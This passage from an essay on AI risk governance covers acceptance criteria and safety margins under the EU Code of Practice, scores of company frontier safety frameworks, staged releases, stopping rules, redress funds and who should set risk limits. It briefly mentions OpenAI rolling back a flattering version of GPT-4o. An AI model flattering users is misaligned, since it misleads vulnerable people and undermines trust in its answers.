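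If tiers don't suit a risk, a provider may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four that the Code specifies. A provider that treated harm to distressed users as a systemic risk could therefore limit the rate of bad answers instead, for instance to 0.3%.

The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which has to allow for changes after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. To help set the margin, the company can look at how accurate similar assessments have been. OpenAI once forecast how often replies would encourage emotional reliance, and the actual rate was three times the forecast. A provider with that record and a limit of 0.3% should release a model only if the forecast rate is 0.1% or less. In the example, the forecast would be 1,800 bad answers a week, and the true number could reach 5,400 without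 exceeding the limit.

The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the beginning. Each risk has to be acceptable individually, as does the total, so a company apparently can't offset an unacceptable risk of manipulation with unusually good protection against cyberattacks.

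Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain in detail, in a report on the model to the AI Office, why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins it used. The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

That last requirement may be the most useful for an assistant whose uses keep changing. In the example, the provider could write that its reasons no longer hold if monitoring finds a bad-answer rate above 0.3%, if the number of distressed users doubles, or if it adds a memory feature it has not tested. Later readers of the report can check whether any of these has happened.

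Under the Code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and decides whether it has met them. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the criteria and can question them, but it has no common number to compare them with.

### The limits companies set for themselves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies have since published frameworks that try to define which capabilities would require them to act, for example by pausing deployment. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

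*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores shown are from the paper's 2026 revision. The second column covers the part most relevant here, which includes setting a limit and showing that the remaining risk stays below it.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
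|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best score of any company on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median, which means that much of the gap is a matter of choice. The combined score for analysis and evaluation is only 39%, which suggests that no company has yet worked out how to do this part well.

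No company stated its limit as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on them. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice or public input on their limits.

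Some frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones, and OpenAI's framework had a comparable clause.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than how they behave, so a careless company that promised a lot would score higher than a careful one with a short framework. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had assessed.

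These frameworks also deal with catastrophes, so a company could keep every promise in its framework while its assistant gave 18,000 bad answers a week to people in distress. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers such frameworks most valuable for risks where a model offers more than existing tools do. That is a reasonable way to set priorities for weapons and cyberattacks, but everyday harms then need an acceptance criterion somewhere else. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's emotional reliance test. With a limit published in advance, everyone could have seen whether the drop was small enough to accept.

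### Uses that nobody can enter in the sum

Every approach so far needs a list of harms to judge. An assessor can multiply the number of distressed users by a failure rate, but the risk record leaves out unforeseen uses, so the estimated total is too low by an unknown amount. People may forget this when they see a precise figure. Fry argues that for some AI technologies neither the probability nor the impact of harm can be calculated. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

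This objection is correct, and no formula resolves it. Waiting until every use is known would mean never releasing a general assistant. But a provider can limit how many people an unknown harm affects and how long it lasts.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that limits the risk from each component of an AI system and re-estimates it as the system is used. A provider could adapt this by reserving part of its budget for hazards nobody has seen. In the earlier Good–Turing example, about 30,000 of every billion conversations belonged to unseen hazardous types of use. If the assistant handled 5% of those badly, it would give 1,500 bad answers. A provider that had a billion conversations a week and tolerated 5,000 bad answers would then allow only 3,500 from known hazards. But the estimate can't measure how severe the unknown harms are.

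A provider can limit unexpected harm by releasing a new feature gradually. Suppose the feature harms one user in 100,000. Releasing it to all 1.2 billion users would harm 12,000 people, while releasing it to 1% of them first would harm 120. If one in 20 of those people complained, the provider would have six similar reports to investigate. The Code lists staged access among its examples of safeguards. Staged access works badly for harms that take months to develop. The first users also take on a risk for everyone else's benefit, so the provider should tell them that they are testing something new.

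A provider that hosts its own model can roll it back to the previous version within a day or so, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. At 18,000 bad answers a week, each day of delay adds about 2,600, so the provider has to keep the previous version ready and practise the switch. The provider can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, or undo harm already done.

A provider can decide before release what evidence would make it stop. Suppose it expects 0.1% of relevant answers to be bad and checks a random 20,000 each week. It should find about 20 bad ones. If the rule is to stop at 35, chance alone would trigger it about once in 13 years. If the true rate doubled, the count would have about an 80% chance of reaching 35 in the first week.

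A rule like this covers only failures that the provider already counts. For unforeseen uses, the provider needs a broader rule, such as pausing a feature after three unrelated reports of serious harm of a kind not in the risk record. The strange emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 might have triggered that rule. The provider should write the rule down early, because after a popular launch someone is likely to argue that the reports don't count. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had no clear, binding commitment to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient.

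**Funds for redress.** The provider can also set money aside for people it harms in ways it did not predict. In the example, one cent per user per week would come to $624 million a year, enough to pay $1 million each to 624 people. A fund could pay people without a lawsuit, although someone would still have to decide whether the assistant had contributed to the injury. A fund doesn't make anyone safer by itself, and a company might come to accept the payments as an expense and let the harm continue. But if the public has to accept unknown risks so that a product can exist, the people who are harmed shouldn't have to bear the whole loss themselves.

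All of these measures work only if the first cases are small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. That is usually so with bad advice, but not with a pandemic started with a model's help. For harms on that scale, the provider has to rely on capability tests and strict limits before release, with a much larger safety margin, because it may not be able to learn from the first case.

### Who should decide

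At present the provider decides how much remaining risk to accept. The practical reasons are that it knows its model best and that the technology changes faster than rules do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that the variety of company approaches encourages experiments but makes it hard to compare developers or to see how much each contributes to the overall risk. It called for more standardised tiers.

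The main problem is that the provider earns money from a release while other people bear the risk. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that *society* is willing to accept, and recommends that developers consult the public and regulators when they set it.

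HSE's limit for major industrial accidents shows how a society can reach such a decision. It began with the refineries and chemical works on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Experts estimated the danger to nearby residents, Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the sites ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. Because elected politicians made that judgment, residents knew whom to blame for it. HSE later used that level of risk as a guide for other sites, where the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year.

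The same division of work would suit assistants. Legislators or a regulator would set the highest acceptable risk for the most exposed users and decide how that risk is counted, so that no provider could meet the limit by averaging over all users. They should first hear from people who have been suicidal or psychotic, including some who found an assistant helpful at the time, and from parents. Providers would choose how to stay below the limit and publish their reasons, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch would have the power to stop it.

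Countries will disagree about how much risk to accept. HSE accepts that what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another. A refinery operates in one country, but the same conversational model is used in nearly all of them. A provider could apply the strictest limit everywhere or adjust its safeguards by country. The second option is cheaper, but the provider would then have to explain to users in the less protected countries why it didn't give them the safer version it already had.
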